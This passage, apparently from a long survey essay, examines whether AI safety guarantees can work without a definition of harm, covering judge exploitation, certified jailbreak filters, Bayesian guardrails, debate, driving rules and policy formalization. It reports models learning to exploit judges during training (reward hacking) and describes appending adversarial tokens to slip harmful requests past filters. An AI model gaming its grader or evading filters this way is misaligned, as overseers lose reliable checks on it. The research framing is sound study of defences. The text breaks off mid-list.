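The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8% of its attempts before training, 24% after training with Robometer, and 10% after training on actual success. In another simulated task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. It fell to zero in the other two.

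Their predictions required only a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, with a simulator or a person labelling each outcome. The predictions were right in all nine main studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. A developer could check a text classifier in a similar way, by finding out which harmful answers a chatbot already gives and how the classifier scores them. But this check covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label, and a chatbot might learn a new kind during training.

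Language models can exploit a judge in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small language model learned to answer medical questions while GPT-4o mini graded its answers against lists of criteria. Its answers to a separate set of questions were graded by both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that played no part in the training. The score GPT-4o mini gave climbed to 72%. The score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave peaked at 31.2% after 240 training steps and then fell, even though GPT-4o mini's kept rising.

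Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for the model to rely on one trick. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was about 57% with this change and 50% without it. The score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. Claude is also a stand-in, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its scores are not ground truth. They base their conclusion on the two judges' scores moving in opposite directions, which a constant bias in either judge couldn't explain.

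### What certified text filters certify

Some researchers have proved that a text filter will withstand certain attacks. An attacker can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of apparently meaningless tokens to the end. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed a defence called "erase-and-check". It works as follows:

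- Choose the largest number of added tokens to defend against, d.
- Run the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to d.
- Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker adds up to d tokens to a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter would have flagged the original, erase-and-check will flag the attacked version, whatever tokens the attacker chose. For any collection of harmful requests, it follows that:

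> share of attacked requests that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of original requests that the filter flags.

Kumar and colleagues can therefore certify the defence without trying any attacks, just by measuring how often the filter flags ordinary harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model, flagged 92% of 520 such requests, and a smaller model they trained for the task flagged all 120 it was given. These rates are also the "certified accuracy" of erase-and-check.

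Like the inequality for stop signs, this one limits the failures of a whole system by the misses of a classifier. The certificate shows that adding tokens can't get a request past the filter if the filter would have flagged it without them. It doesn't protect against the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed even without added tokens, or against an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it. Kumar and colleagues stress that the defence depends on the filter.

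Sometimes added words should change the filter's verdict. Suppose the filter flags "How could someone poison a dog". Adding "by accident, and how can I prevent it?" turns this into a sensible question from a pet owner, but erase-and-check must still flag it if the added text is no more than d tokens long. A shortened version can also seem more harmful than the full prompt, as when "How do I kill weeds?" becomes "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues trained their smaller filter on shortened versions of safe prompts to reduce this problem. With d = 20, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the smaller filter.

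The method needs far more checks if the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the prompt. When all the additions are at the end, defending against 20 tokens takes 21 checks. Defending against 6 tokens scattered through a 100-token prompt takes about 1.3 billion, because the method must check every version of the prompt with up to 6 tokens removed.

More recent certificates also concern how stable a verdict is. *CluCERT* (2025) calculates how many words an attacker can change in a text without changing the classifier's verdict. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a classifier that judges many randomly altered copies of a text, provided that the most common verdict leads the next by a large enough margin. Either method could certify that a verdict is stable even if the verdict is wrong.

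### Has the problem only moved?

In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argued that proofs of safety often replace one problem with another. A developer who proves that an AI system is safe relative to a model of the world still has to convince everyone that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why we think it will or won't.

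The same objection applies to classifiers, since anyone who wants to rely on the stop-sign theorem has to be convinced that g recognises stop signs. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection for world models by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that a proof is worth the effort. Engineers could test f on the same labelled photographs they would use to test g, and count how often it fails to brake. If the theorem is true, f misses no more of those signs than g does, so testing f directly would give at least as good a limit on how often it fails to brake.

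The proof has an advantage over testing when engineers keep changing f. If they adjust f after every test, it may end up doing well on the test photographs and badly on others. The theorem covers every possible image, so fitting f to the test photographs isn't enough to satisfy it. As long as g stays fixed, engineers can prove the theorem again for each new version of f and use the same miss rate.

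An independent laboratory could also test g without seeing a manufacturer's controller, and report g's miss rate in different conditions. Suppose g misses 1% of clean signs and 30% of snow-covered ones. If 1 visible sign in 30 is covered in snow, the overall miss rate is about 2%, as before. If 1 in 3 is covered, the miss rate is almost 11%, and the limit rises from 1 unprotected frame in 5,000 to about 1 in 940. Nobody has to repeat the proof to calculate the new limit, but the laboratory does have to think of testing g on snow-covered signs, so it would need the kind of threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

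His objection is harder to answer for language models. He said that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, was far too large for verification tools to handle. Partly for this reason, Kezins and Ekka still verified only the last layer of their classifiers in 2026. For a large chatbot, the practical option is usually to filter its answers with g. The proof then takes one line, and nearly all the work is in showing that g recognises harm. Changing the chatbot can also change g's miss rate, so developers would have to measure that rate again after each round of training.

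## Can a theorem leave harm undefined?

Some theorems about harm need neither a definition nor a classifier, because they remain true when "harmful" is replaced by any other predicate. For example, if each of a chatbot's answers has a probability of at most ε of being harmful, then the probability that at least one of n answers is harmful is at most n × ε. The same is true of answers that contain spelling mistakes. But to show that a particular chatbot will probably do no harm in its next 1,000 answers, we need a value for ε, which we can't estimate without deciding which answers are harmful.

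### A cautious estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a more substantial theorem of this type. It concerns a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI system's action if the action is too likely to cause harm. In the theorem, harm is an event H that either happens (H = 1) or doesn't (H = 0). One of the causal definitions of harm could determine whether H = 1, but so could any other rule that gives a yes or no answer.

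The guardrail uses a collection of theories. Each theory describes how the world produces the data the guardrail observes, and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Each theory also starts with a prior probability, which the guardrail updates with Bayes' rule as data arrive to get the theory's posterior probability.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Taking a vote could be dangerous if the right member is in the minority. Following the most worried member would be safe, but someone with wild ideas could then block every action. The guardrail instead looks for a theory that is both plausible and cautious, by maximising:

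> P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D),

where τ is a theory, D is the data so far, and x is the proposed action and its circumstances. The first factor is the theory's posterior probability, and the second is the probability of harm under that theory. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 0.2 | 20% | 0.040 |
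| C | 0.1 | 30% | 0.030 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the guardrail estimates the probability of harm at 20%. Averaging the three theories' estimates, weighted by their posteriors, would give 7.7%.

The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, and that the true theory is in the collection with a prior above zero. If these assumptions hold, there is certain to be a point after which the guardrail's estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

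The proof is short. Write p for a theory's posterior and h for its probability of harm. Let τ* be the true theory and τ̃ the one the guardrail chooses. As data accumulate, τ* eventually becomes the most probable theory and stays that way. From then on:

> p(τ*) × h(τ̃) ≥ p(τ̃) × h(τ̃) ≥ p(τ*) × h(τ*).

The first step holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by p(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*). The proof would be the same if h were the probability of rain, because it doesn't depend on what h measures.

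In the example, the estimate of 20% is high enough if A or B is true, but too low if C is. The theorem rules out such an underestimate only once there is enough data for the true theory to lead, and it doesn't specify how much data that takes.

Independence is also unrealistic, because an AI system's own actions affect what it observes. A second theorem does not assume it. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the probability that the estimate is never too low is at least 1 − δ.

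If the three theories started with equal priors and we want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The guardrail then keeps all three, and its estimate rises to 30%. With a million theories and equal priors, α would have to be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail would discard a theory only after the data had made it extremely improbable.

### The exploding slot machine

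Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simple game. An agent chooses one of ten levers on each turn, for up to 25 turns. Each lever has ten features that are either on or off. A lever's average reward is the number of its "on" features that appear in a hidden list, and each reward varies randomly around that average. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and each list is one theory. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends.

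The experiment used 10,000 games for each setting. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories. For 95% confidence in this game, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the guarantee seems to require a guardrail that lets the agent do very little.

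Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of causing one. If an agent takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the probability of at least one explosion is about 93%. A limit on the risk from each action can therefore be far too weak for a system that acts many times.

### Where the missing definition reappears

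In the game, harm is defined as a payment above the threshold. A guardrail for a real system would need something to replace this definition. Bengio and colleagues say that developers don't have to write down a safety constraint, but do need a process that produces data about harm. They leave the design of that process to future work.

The assumption that one of the theories is true also becomes more demanding, because that theory must be right about harm as well as about the rest of the world. If every theory counts only physical injuries as harm, the guardrail will never block an action for making someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot, however much data it has.

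Suppose instead that two theories make the same predictions about everything the guardrail observes, but only one counts emotional dependence as harm. No observation can then change the ratio of their probabilities. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. The guarantee holds even though the disagreement about harm is unresolved, but only because the guardrail uses the higher of the two harm estimates. If there are many such disagreements, the guardrail may block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

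They also point out that recorded harm can differ from actual harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well. But if nurses in a hospital stop reporting patients' falls, the theory about records will fit the data better, and the theory we want will lose probability.

With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the records first fail. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail could then block the first attempt. But this wouldn't help if the records were wrong from the start, for example because the hospital had never recorded anxiety. The theorem would then limit the probability of recorded harm.

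Calculating the exact probability of every theory is also impractical for a realistic system, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate the limits with a neural network. They warn that the system that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors, much as a chatbot can learn to get past a classifier.

We can't conclude that any particular action is safe until someone supplies the predicate that defines harm. But if one of a developer's theories about harm is right, there is a way to combine the theories that will probably not underestimate the danger.

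### Arbitrary sets of good and bad outputs

Other theorems start by dividing everything a model could write into good and bad outputs, or by giving each output a score. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true score from −1 to 1 for a type of behaviour, such as politeness. They also assume that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one that is sufficiently different from it. They prove that some prompts make the whole model behave about as badly as the badly behaved component, however small that component's share of the mixture.

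The score can measure anything, so the theorem applies to harm if its assumptions hold for harm. But we need the scores to find out whether a particular chatbot has a badly behaved component. Wolf and colleagues had no way to separate a real model into its components, so in their experiments they approximated the components with models trained on labelled statements. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly studies how far training can improve a model according to a fixed reward, and the limits it gives rely on an ideal "gold" reward.

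Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They are mainly interested in false statements, but E can be any set of plausible texts. They turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They then imagine testing this classifier on a mixture of half valid training texts and half randomly chosen errors. If it misclassifies a share m of them, then:

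> the model's error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often the classifier accepts the model's own texts and how often it accepts training texts. It is usually small for a model that has only learned to imitate its training data.

The proof bounds 2m, which is the share of errors that the classifier accepts plus the share of valid texts that it rejects. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The share of valid texts rejected is at most δ plus the probability that the model writes any rejected text. A rejected text is either an error or one of at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding these bounds gives the formula.

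A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If m is 20% and δ is 2%, the model must give a wrong date at least 37% of the time.

The theorem holds for any way of dividing texts, so it would still be true if E were the set of harmful texts. But it would probably tell us nothing about harm. There are probably at least as many harmless texts as harmful ones, so |V|/|E| would be 1 or more. The limit would then be zero or negative unless m was above 50%, meaning that the classifier did worse than a coin toss. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, which here would mean no harmful texts, but text from the internet includes plenty of them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contain some.

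Even for false statements, the result doesn't make errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise reply "I don't know". This model would never be wrong, but its δ would be large.

### Avoiding an unknown harmful set

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether a program can learn to avoid harmful texts without being told in advance which texts are harmful. The program receives an endless series of examples, each labeled as belonging to K, the texts it should learn to write, or to H, the harmful ones. Some texts belong to both, so an example labeled K may appear again later with the label H. After some finite time, the program must write only new texts that are in K but not in H. If only finitely many texts are in K but not in H, it must report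 that instead.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that a successful program always exists when there is no harmful set. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that when there is a harmful set, no program succeeds in every case. A program that did could also tell whether one set of texts lies entirely inside another, by treating the second as harmful and checking whether the first still contained anything safe. It could then use this ability to identify exactly which set its examples came from, which E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 is impossible in general.

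The task becomes possible if there are infinitely many safe texts for every candidate K and H. The program can then use the smallest K and the largest H that fit the examples. Suppose the texts are whole numbers, and the harmful ones are either the multiples of 4 or all the even numbers. A program that writes only odd numbers is safe either way. But if all whole numbers might be harmful, avoiding every possibly harmful number would leave the program with nothing to write.

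Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that defining harm too broadly can make safe generation impossible, but they note that some harmful sets are easy to avoid, such as all texts containing the word "bomb". The impossibility result is therefore about the worst case, and we can't tell how close real harm is to that case without knowing more about H, the set of harmful texts. The setup also makes the program's task much easier, since every harmful text eventually appears with the correct label, but someone still has to decide which texts to label as harmful.

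### Human judgement as an oracle

A theorem can also leave a predicate such as harm undefined and have people judge whether it applies when necessary. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question. In one example, a passage of a long legal contract is correct if people would judge it to be correct.

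Reading the whole contract would take people too long, so two AI systems, A and B, debate it. In the simplest version, A writes out every step of an argument that the contract is sound, B points to a step it thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step, however long the argument is. B can point to any mistake A makes, and the person will reject B's complaint if the step is correct, so the honest side can always win.

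People don't always agree, so another version treats each answer from O as random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning that leaves out any with a clear flaw. A might estimate that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed. If B disputes this, a sample of people judge the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

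In this version, an honest A wins at least three fifths of the time when the right answer is yes, and a dishonest A wins at most two fifths of the time when the right answer is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes mistakes rarer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this theorem in Lean. They didn't need to define a flawed study, because the theorem holds for any O.

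The fixed number of judgements depends on K, which here measures how much a small change in people's judgements could affect the final answer. With K = 1, the paper's protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, although the Lean version uses different constants.

Treating judgement as a black box has another drawback. Some famous theorems show that a weak computer can check the work of a single, much more powerful one, but they require a precise definition of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these theorems become false once the task involves consulting a black box, or oracle, which is why they have two competing systems debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies when a single system can be enough for tasks with an oracle. Other recent work keeps two debaters and tries to reduce the work people must do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) aims to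 use few questions to the oracle, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read.

This approach partly answers one objection to defining harm as whatever a group of wise humans would judge harmful, which is that no computer could consult them about everything. If people could judge whether an answer is harmful by checking a long argument step by step, a debate could reach the same verdict after they check only a little of it. This requires debaters that can predict people's judgements accurately, and an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. But a powerful AI system may reach some of its conclusions in ways that nobody could follow.

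The verdict could still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, and they leave open whether their theorems can allow for some wrong answers. If a study has a serious flaw that only 10% of people notice, the honest estimate in the debate is 10%, so the study stays in the review.

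## Can narrower conditions, or definitions written by AI, take the place of harm?

A developer can replace the concept of harm with a narrower condition that is easy to define, such as "the robot's arm never presses on anyone with a force above 100 newtons". The best-developed example is a definition of dangerous driving.

### A formula for dangerous driving

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They rejected defining a safe car as one that is never in an accident, because no car can meet that standard. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop them from swerving into it, and it can avoid that situation only by staying parked.

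RSS starts instead from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when doing something that could hurt others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case. RSS replaces this judgement with mathematical versions of five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind".

Suppose one car follows another along a single-lane road. The distance between them is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision even in this sequence of events:

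- The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the definition allows, at a rate B.
- The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and meanwhile speeds up at a rate a.
- The rear car then brakes at a rate b until it stops.

If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w, the smallest safe distance is:

> d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is the distance it covers while braking. The last term is how far the front car travels before it stops.

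For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 31 metres before it responds, speeding up to 32 metres per second, and another 128 metres while braking. The front car stops after 56.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous if the distance is less than *d*. The rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, but after that it must brake at *b* or more until the distance is at least *d*. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe.

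They prove that a car that always responds properly never hits the one in front. Two cars can't collide while the distance between them is safe, because the distance has to become unsafe first. When it does, there is still just enough room for the proper response, which continues until the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same reasoning then applies to the next dangerous situation.

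The theorem doesn't restrict how the car drives when the distance is safe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design that takes advantage of this. A complex driving system, such as a neural network, controls the car until the situation becomes dangerous, when a simple backup controller takes over and carries out the proper response. Engineers have to verify the backup controller and the switching mechanism, but not the complex system.

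### Choosing the numbers

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 45 metres. A rear car that started 103 metres behind and did the worst that RSS permits would then hit it at about 34 km/h.

A larger B makes this less likely but increases the safe distance. If B is infinite, the rear car has to allow for the front car stopping instantly, and the safe distance in the example rises to 159 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. Even 103 metres is much more than the 60 metres a driver following the two-second rule would leave. The researchers argue that regulators should set the numbers, perhaps with different values for robots and people. A robot that responded in half a second would need only 79 metres.

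Road conditions make the choice harder. If the rear car is only guaranteed to brake at 2 metres per second squared, the safe distance in the example is 231 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that nobody would want a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions and proving safety separately in each. The car would then have to detect which region it was in. A sudden change, such as the road turning icy, could also make a situation unsafe even though every car had followed the rules.

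RSS has had some influence outside research. "Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving" lists legal liability, safety metrics, regulations and standards among the applications of RSS. In 2022, the engineering organisation IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions about other road users to use in safety models like RSS. It specifies which kinds of assumption to consider, including how hard others might brake, but does not set their values.

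People can also check a formula this short, unlike the weights of a neural network. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error that a reader found in the original derivation of the safe distance.

But RSS covers only part of what people mean by dangerous driving. It concerns collisions the car would be responsible for, so a car can satisfy it and still frighten its passengers or take a sick person to the wrong hospital. It also assumes the car measures speeds and distances correctly, which depends on its cameras and other sensors.

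### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues suggested in 2016 that engineers specify a whole vehicle when one of its parts is too hard to specify. We can define a collision by the positions of solid objects, even though nobody can define a pedestrian by pixels. Engineers can then derive what the vision system has to do from the requirement for the whole vehicle.

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, responds in half a second, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It travels 7.5 metres while responding and 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. For the car to avoid hitting stationary objects, its vision system must report any solid object in its path while the object is still at least 30 metres away. The system could mistake a pedestrian for a statue and still meet this requirement, so we don't need a definition of "pedestrian".

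A car that brakes hard for every object will also brake for plastic bags, which makes the ride unpleasant and could cause accidents behind it. To let the car drive over a bag but not a child, someone has to specify the difference. A proof about the vision system would also need a renderer.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also favour specifying whole systems. They note that safety requirements are about objects and how they move, not pixels. They recommend that the neural network turn each image into an explicit description of the scene, with a measure of its uncertainty, so that a verifier can reason about the description. They warn engineers not to treat this description as ground truth, because it can be wrong.

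This approach works for cars because the requirement for the whole system, avoiding collisions, is clearer than the requirement for its parts. With a chatbot, a requirement about how the text affects people would again need a definition of harm. The approach could still help with some AI agents. If an agent handles a company's payments, a developer could try to prove that it never sends more than £1,000 a day to a new account. That limit is clearly defined, but it allows the agent to send £900 to a fraudster.

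### Conditions that are sufficient for safety

A condition C doesn't have to match harmlessness exactly to support a proof. We only need the bridge premise that everything that satisfies C is harmless:

> for every output y, if C(y) then not Harmful(y).

If we prove that a system's outputs always satisfy C, we have also proved that they are never harmful. Some harmless outputs may fail to satisfy C, in which case the system is more restricted than it needs to be.

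*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a similar point about world models. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A guarantee may also need to cover only a short period, if the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone renews the guarantee before the period ends.

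It is hard to find a condition that is both sufficient for safety and useful. Suppose a pharmacy's machine gives each customer at most 4 grams of paracetamol a day, the usual limit for a healthy adult. This limit is easy to define, and it is probably easy to prove that the machine obeys it. But it isn't sufficient, because some customers have liver disease and others already take a cold remedy that contains the drug. A limit of zero would prevent overdoses from the machine's tablets but make the machine useless to people in pain.

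A chatbot that never answers is harmless in this sense. A more useful chatbot has to deal with cases like the note about the spare key, where the harm depends on who reads it. Sufficient conditions seem most promising where harm depends on something measurable, such as force, speed or temperature.

Sometimes nobody can write even a narrow condition. For example, video services adjust picture quality to the speed of a viewer's connection, and it is often hard to say whether a particular choice was wrong. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues derive conditions from older programs that engineers already trust. They group similar connection states, collect the choices the older programs made in each group, and require a new neural network to make one of those choices.

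However, companies adopt the network because it can do better than the older programs, so some departures from them are improvements. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their specifications as guidance, not strict requirements. There is also no trusted older program for judging harm. The nearest equivalent would be human experts, and the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study often disagreed.

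### Giving "safe" a new meaning

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their definitions to agree with how people judge responsibility on the road. They considered making the rear car responsible whenever it hits the car in front, but a front car might roll backwards down a hill into the car behind, so they concluded that the rule was wrong and refined it.

Other authors simply stipulate what a word will mean. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define three terms:

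- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

One proof shows that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI. It adapts the proof for the halting problem, using a program, G, that runs forever if the system says G always stops. That claim would then be false, so a safe system never makes it, and G stops. Anyone who assumes the system is safe can follow this argument, and can therefore solve a problem the system can't.

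The theorem is correct for these definitions, but they drop most of the usual meaning of "safe". Under them, a chatbot that gives accurate instructions for poisoning someone is safe, and one that gets a composer's birthday wrong is not. Most people would call this property accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a harmless AGI is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan say that other interpretations of safety may be enough in practice, and that specifying safety objectives for complex tasks is a separate difficulty.

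### Translating policies into logic

AI could also write the definitions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) says that language models have made "autoformalization" practical. This is the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements that a computer can check. One use is to make sure that chatbots follow company policy. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a small model to translate policy documents into formulas for Z3, a program that can check whether a set of formulas is consistent.

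For example, a shop's policy might be that customers can return anything within 30 days unless they bought it in a sale. A model could translate this as:

> for every item i, Refundable(i) if and only if Days(i) ≤ 30 and not Sale(i).

If the shop's chatbot promises a refund for a sale item bought 10 days ago, Z3 will find that the promise contradicts the policy.

This works because the shop's records already contain the date and price of every purchase. Now suppose the policy is "Never give harmful advice". A model could translate it as:

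> for every answer y that the chatbot gives, not Harmful(y).

The translation is perfect, but it leaves Harmful undefined. The model could then write a definition, but we couldn't check it against the policy, which uses the word "harmful" without defining it. Someone would have to decide whether the definition was good.

Even when the policy is clear, its formal translation can leave out a rule or change its meaning. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tries to catch both kinds of error. It first splits the policy into numbered requirements, so that someone can check whether each has a formal counterpart. It then translates each formal rule back into English without access to the original, and compares the result with the original. Finally, it checks whether the formal version gives the same verdicts on real decisions as a language model that has read the original policy.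 The paper acknowledges that this last step measures agreement with the model's reading of the policy, which may differ from what the policy's writers meant.

### How often are the translations right?

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and report that language models usually produce formulas with correct syntax, which a computer can read, but that the formulas often have the wrong meaning. They rate the evidence that over 90% of translations into temporal logic have correct syntax as "Moderate", since several studies support it. They give the figures for correct meaning mentioned earlier, 24.8% and 34.2%, their lowest rating, "Very Low".

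Both of these figures come from one benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which Dantas and colleagues found through another survey, *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025). Zuo and colleagues gave language models descriptions of simple tasks, such as turning two towers of blocks upside down, and asked them to write the starting position and the goal in a formal planning language. A conventional program can then work out the moves.

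Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had correct syntax and 94.4% described a task that could be solved, but only 24.8% described the right task. In most cases, a planning program would therefore have produced a valid plan for the wrong task. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, described the right task in 34.2% of cases after extra training on such translations.

These results are weaker evidence about today's models than they seem. The models date from 2024, and the tasks come from three artificial settings. Many of the errors also came from a single mistake. The models divided objects into types, which is common in this planning language but wrong in two of the three settings. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

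In another study in the survey, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 real requirements from two aerospace systems into temporal logic. One incorrect formula required the system to produce an output as soon as it entered a certain mode, which the original requirement did not.

More recent results vary widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) also translate requirements into temporal logic. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether models can write specifications for problems from programming contests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compares specifications that language models and experts wrote for 110 programs, and lets the models try again when a test exposes a mistake.

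| Study | Correct syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, GPT-4o | – | 43.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard*, Mistral Nemo 12B | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex | (only specifications that compiled) | 63.8% |
| *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* | – | 96.4% |

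The studies use different tasks and different tests of meaning, so the table doesn't show a trend. But the last result suggests that models can do very well when the task is clear and they get feedback from tests. Specifications written by people are also imperfect. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), specifications written by language models passed a strict check for 36.0% of problems, compared with 30.5% for those written by people.

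A proof can succeed even if the specification requires too little and covers too few inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that should switch the case of each letter and leave other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a specification, and a verifier proved that the program met it. But the specification required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also have met it. The specification also excluded characters such as "+" and "~", so the proof didn't cover them.

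A model that is shown the program when it writes a specification can copy the program's mistakes into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models have difficulty distinguishing a specification that fits the requirement from one that fits only a faulty program. If the specification includes the program's mistake, a proof can show that the program meets the specification even though it doesn't meet the requirement.

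### Asking people about cases instead of formulas

Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what someone wants. Most people can't check the match themselves, because they can't read formulas. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that asks them about examples instead. It generates several programs that might be what the user wants, looks for an input on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined".

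For example, the user might ask for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some of the programs return [2, 2] and others return [2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

An AI system could do the same with definitions of harm. Suppose a pharmacy wants to define harmful advice about paracetamol, and a language model proposes three definitions:

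- A: the answer mentions a dose above 4 grams a day.
- B: the answer recommends a dose above 4 grams a day.
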